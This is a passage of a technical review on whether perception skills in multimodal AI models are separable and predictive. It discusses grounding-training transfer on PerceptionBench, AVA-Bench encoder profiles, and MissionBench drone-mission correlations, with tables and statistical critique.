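A cleaner way to test whether skills are separate is to train one and see which others improve. Yao and colleagues, whose enlarged close-ups raised scores on PerceptionBench, came close to this by training two Qwen models only to locate elements on computer screens. Given an instruction such as "open the print menu", the model can crop and enlarge parts of the screenshot before choosing a point in it. The answer is correct if the point falls inside the right element.

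Yao and colleagues first trained the models to imitate successful attempts by a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct points and useful crops. Throughout training, they froze the vision encoder, the component that turns the image into numbers for the language model. Any improvement must therefore come from where the models look and how they use the encoder's output.

The table shows PerceptionBench accuracy after imitation and after reinforcement learning.

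| Skill | Qwen3.5-35B | Change | Qwen3.8-27B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 35.5 → 43.1 | +7.6 | 51.6 → 63.4 | +11.8 |
| Counting | 42.5 → 48.8 | +6.3 | 53.9 → 61.8 | +7.9 |
| Visual relations | 39.7 → 45.2 | +5.5 | 59.7 → 68.5 | +8.8 |
| Fine-grained recognition | 41.8 → 47.0 | +5.2 | 52.1 → 57.6 | +5.5 |
| Hallucination | 28.1 → 31.8 | +3.7 | 33.2 → 43.9 | +10.7 |
| Reading text | 58.5 → 60.4 | +1.9 | 53.7 → 61.6 | +7.8 |
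| Attributes | 47.3 → 48.5 | +1.2 | 55.5 → 65.8 | +10.3 |
| Depth and 3D perception | 37.6 → 37.6 | 0.0 | 50.9 → 50.3 | −0.6 |
| Contextual integration | 38.5 → 38.1 | −0.4 | 44.3 → 52.6 | +8.2 |
| Localisation | 51.3 → 50.0 | −1.3 | 65.5 → 67.6 | +2.1 |
| Overall | 42.1 → 45.1 | +3.0 | 52.6 → 59.7 | +7.1 |

Comparison improved most in both models, while localisation, the skill closest to the training task, hardly changed. Small changes on one skill could be due to chance, but the overall gains were measured on 3,000 questions.

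Localisation had already improved during imitation, from 37.0% to 51.3% in the first model and from 48.5% to 65.5% in the second. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models learned the basic steps of inspecting an image from imitation, and learned from reinforcement learning when inspection is worthwhile. That would help with comparing, counting and checking whether an object is there. It also means a higher counting score needn't come from training on counting.

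The comparison between the two stages is fair because both used the same prompts, cropping tool and limits. The untrained Qwen3.8-27B answered PerceptionBench without the tool, so its score isn't directly comparable with theirs. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating screen elements, giving the untrained model the tool raised its accuracy from 63.4% to 69.3%. A similar effect on PerceptionBench would account for the whole gain after imitation training, from 46.6% to 52.6%.

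Another control shows that locating elements better isn't enough to raise PerceptionBench scores. When Yao and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.5-35B only for correct, properly formatted answers, its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 78.6% to 79.2%, but its PerceptionBench score fell from 42.1% to 40.9%. When they also rewarded good inspection, the scores reached 80.4% and 45.1%. The obvious next experiment is to reward good inspection on a task other than localisation. If PerceptionBench scores rose just as much, the benefit would have little to do with localisation as a skill.

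### Fourteen skills for vision encoders

*AVA-Bench* (Chowdhury, Mai and colleagues, 2025) uses skills to compare vision encoders instead of complete multimodal models. Its 14 skills are localisation, counting, reading text, spatial relations, orientation, absolute and relative depth, and recognising objects, scenes, actions, textures, colours, emotions and fine-grained categories such as species. The benchmark has 218,000 questions from 26 datasets.

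A vision encoder can't answer questions by itself, so researchers usually attach a language model and train the two to work together on general data. But if that data has no questions about distances in metres, the system may get such a question wrong even though the encoder passed on everything needed to answer it, and the error would look like poor vision.

Chowdhury and colleagues therefore train and test each skill on matching data. They split the examples for each skill 80/20 between training and testing, with the same kinds of objects and the same range of answers in both sets. For actions, the CVPR 2026 version of *AVA-Bench* uses up to 40 training videos and 10 test videos per category. The researchers keep the encoder frozen and train the connector that links it to the language model, along with a small add-on to the language model.

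AVA-Bench is also designed to keep skills other than the one being tested out of each question. For example, when the question is how far away a car is, the image has a box around the car, so the system doesn't have to find it.

The drawback of matching is that the scores measure how well a language model can use an encoder's output after training on the skill being tested. A finished multimodal model without that training could judge depth badly even if its encoder scored well.

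The table shows some results for four of the nine encoders. SigLIP 2 and CLIP learned from images paired with text, DINOv2 from images alone, and SAM from outlines of objects.

| Skill | SigLIP 2 | CLIP | DINOv2 | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text (similarity to the right answer, %) | 81.2 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Fine-grained recognition (%) | 90.2 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 40.1 |
| Object recognition (%) | 88.2 | 85.0 | 86.3 | 76.7 |
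| Orientation (%) | 79.2 | 77.8 | 85.5 | 69.4 |
| Relative depth (%) | 97.4 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 94.1 |
| Localisation (overlap with the right box, at most 1) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Colour (error, lower is better) | 12.3 | 19.9 | 21.5 | 9.9 |
| Average rank over 14 skills | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

SAM has the best colour score of all nine encoders but comes eighth or ninth on every other skill. DINOv2 is the best at orientation but can barely read text. An average score would hide these differences, which matter to a developer who needs an encoder to check, for example, which way parts face on a conveyor belt.

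The rankings changed little when Chowdhury and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter language model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Absolute scores may well depend on the language model, but a small one seems to be good enough for comparing encoders. They report that this cuts GPU time per encoder by a factor of eight, from about 230 hours to 28. That figure excludes the separate training for each skill, which takes about four hours, or 56 for all 14. A full profile therefore takes about 84 hours, a little over a third of the time the older method needs.

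### From a profile to a prediction

Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing an encoder by its profile. They also conclude that models usually fail ordinary image questions because of a few specific weak skills rather than generally poor vision. The natural test is to use the profiles to predict scores on ordinary question-answering benchmarks.

The closest they come is an experiment on spatial relations, in which the system must identify where one object is relative to another. Boxes normally mark both objects. When the boxes were removed, the system also had to find the objects, and the encoders' ranking closely matched their ranking on localisation. This experiment shows the effect of adding a skill much better than the comparisons in CrossCheck-Bench do, because the rest of the task stays the same.

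However, the paper describes all nine encoders as nearly perfect at spatial relations with the boxes, but its results table lists only 53.6% for MiDaS, an encoder trained to estimate depth, and 90.2% for SAM. These two are also the worst at localisation. Either the table contains their scores without boxes, or they are weak at spatial relations even with boxes and localisation explains less of the drop.

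Predicting ordinary benchmark scores from these profiles would also need more encoders. With 14 skill scores per encoder and only nine encoders, some weighting of the skills will almost always reproduce any nine benchmark scores exactly, even random ones. The weighting would therefore have to be tested on encoders that weren't used to fit it.

### Does good perception make a good drone pilot?

*Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two perception skills predict performance on a long composite task. In its benchmark, MissionBench, a multimodal model gets a single instruction, such as reading a car's number plate or dropping a package next to a tent, and flies a simulated drone to carry it out. The best of 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 34.8% of the missions. People completed 84.4% with a keyboard and 70.0%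 through the same interface as the models. The tests predate the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models.

To measure perception separately, the researchers showed each model the first image from ten other missions. The model had to draw a box around the target and estimate its distance. Across the 22 models, the accuracy of the boxes correlated with mission progress at 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. The error in distance correlated with progress at −0.32. (A negative figure is expected, because a smaller error is better.)

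Mission progress measures how much closer the drone gets to its target or, on patrols, how well it follows its route. The correlations with actual mission success, recomputed from the published scores, are slightly stronger, at 0.54 and −0.38.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues conclude that perception is necessary but probably isn't the main bottleneck. That may be true, but correlations across 22 models are weak support for it. Even if the models were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from 0.05 to 0.74 for the boxes and from −0.65 to 0.12 for distance. They aren't independent, since 15 of the 22 come from Google or Alibaba.

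A few models can also change the result completely, as a recalculation from the same scores shows:

| Models included | Correlation between box accuracy and mission progress |
|---|---|
| All 22 | 0.46 |
| Without the three with the most successful missions | 0.21 |
| Without the five with almost no overlap between their boxes and the targets | 0.70 |

The three most successful models are all Google's. The five with almost no overlap (0.03 or less) include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers use as examples of models whose perception doesn't match their mission performance. But a model that gives its coordinates in the wrong order or on the wrong scale will score close to zero even if it has found the target. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest distance error, so it evidently could perceive the scene. If the near-zero scores are formatting failures, which the models' raw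 answers would show, localisation predicts mission progress fairly well.

Noisy measurements weaken correlations too. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(R₁ × R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, or how closely each would agree with a repeat of itself. If both were 0.7, a true correlation of 0.66 would appear as 0.46. Ten images is a small sample for measuring a skill, and mission progress also varies between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 20 points over three runs for Gemini 3 Flash.

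A weak correlation doesn't show that a skill is unimportant. Seven of the nine encoders in AVA-Bench scored between 99.1% and 99.7% on spatial relations, so those seven scores can hardly predict anything, but a drone that confused left and right would still fail. A strong correlation wouldn't prove that better localisation leads to better flying, because larger models may improve at both, as in LENS.

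Changing what a model does or receives during a mission is more informative. Navaratnarajah and colleagues normally require the model to draw a box around the target at every step. When they dropped this requirement for Gemini 3 Flash on five easy missions, its success rate fell from 57.1% to 42.9%, while its progress stayed at about 70. Drawing the box may therefore help a model finish a mission more than it helps it get close to the target, but success on these missions varied by about 18 points between runs, so the fall could be chance. Giving the model the correct box and distance at every step would show how many missions fail because it locates the target or estimates distance poorly.
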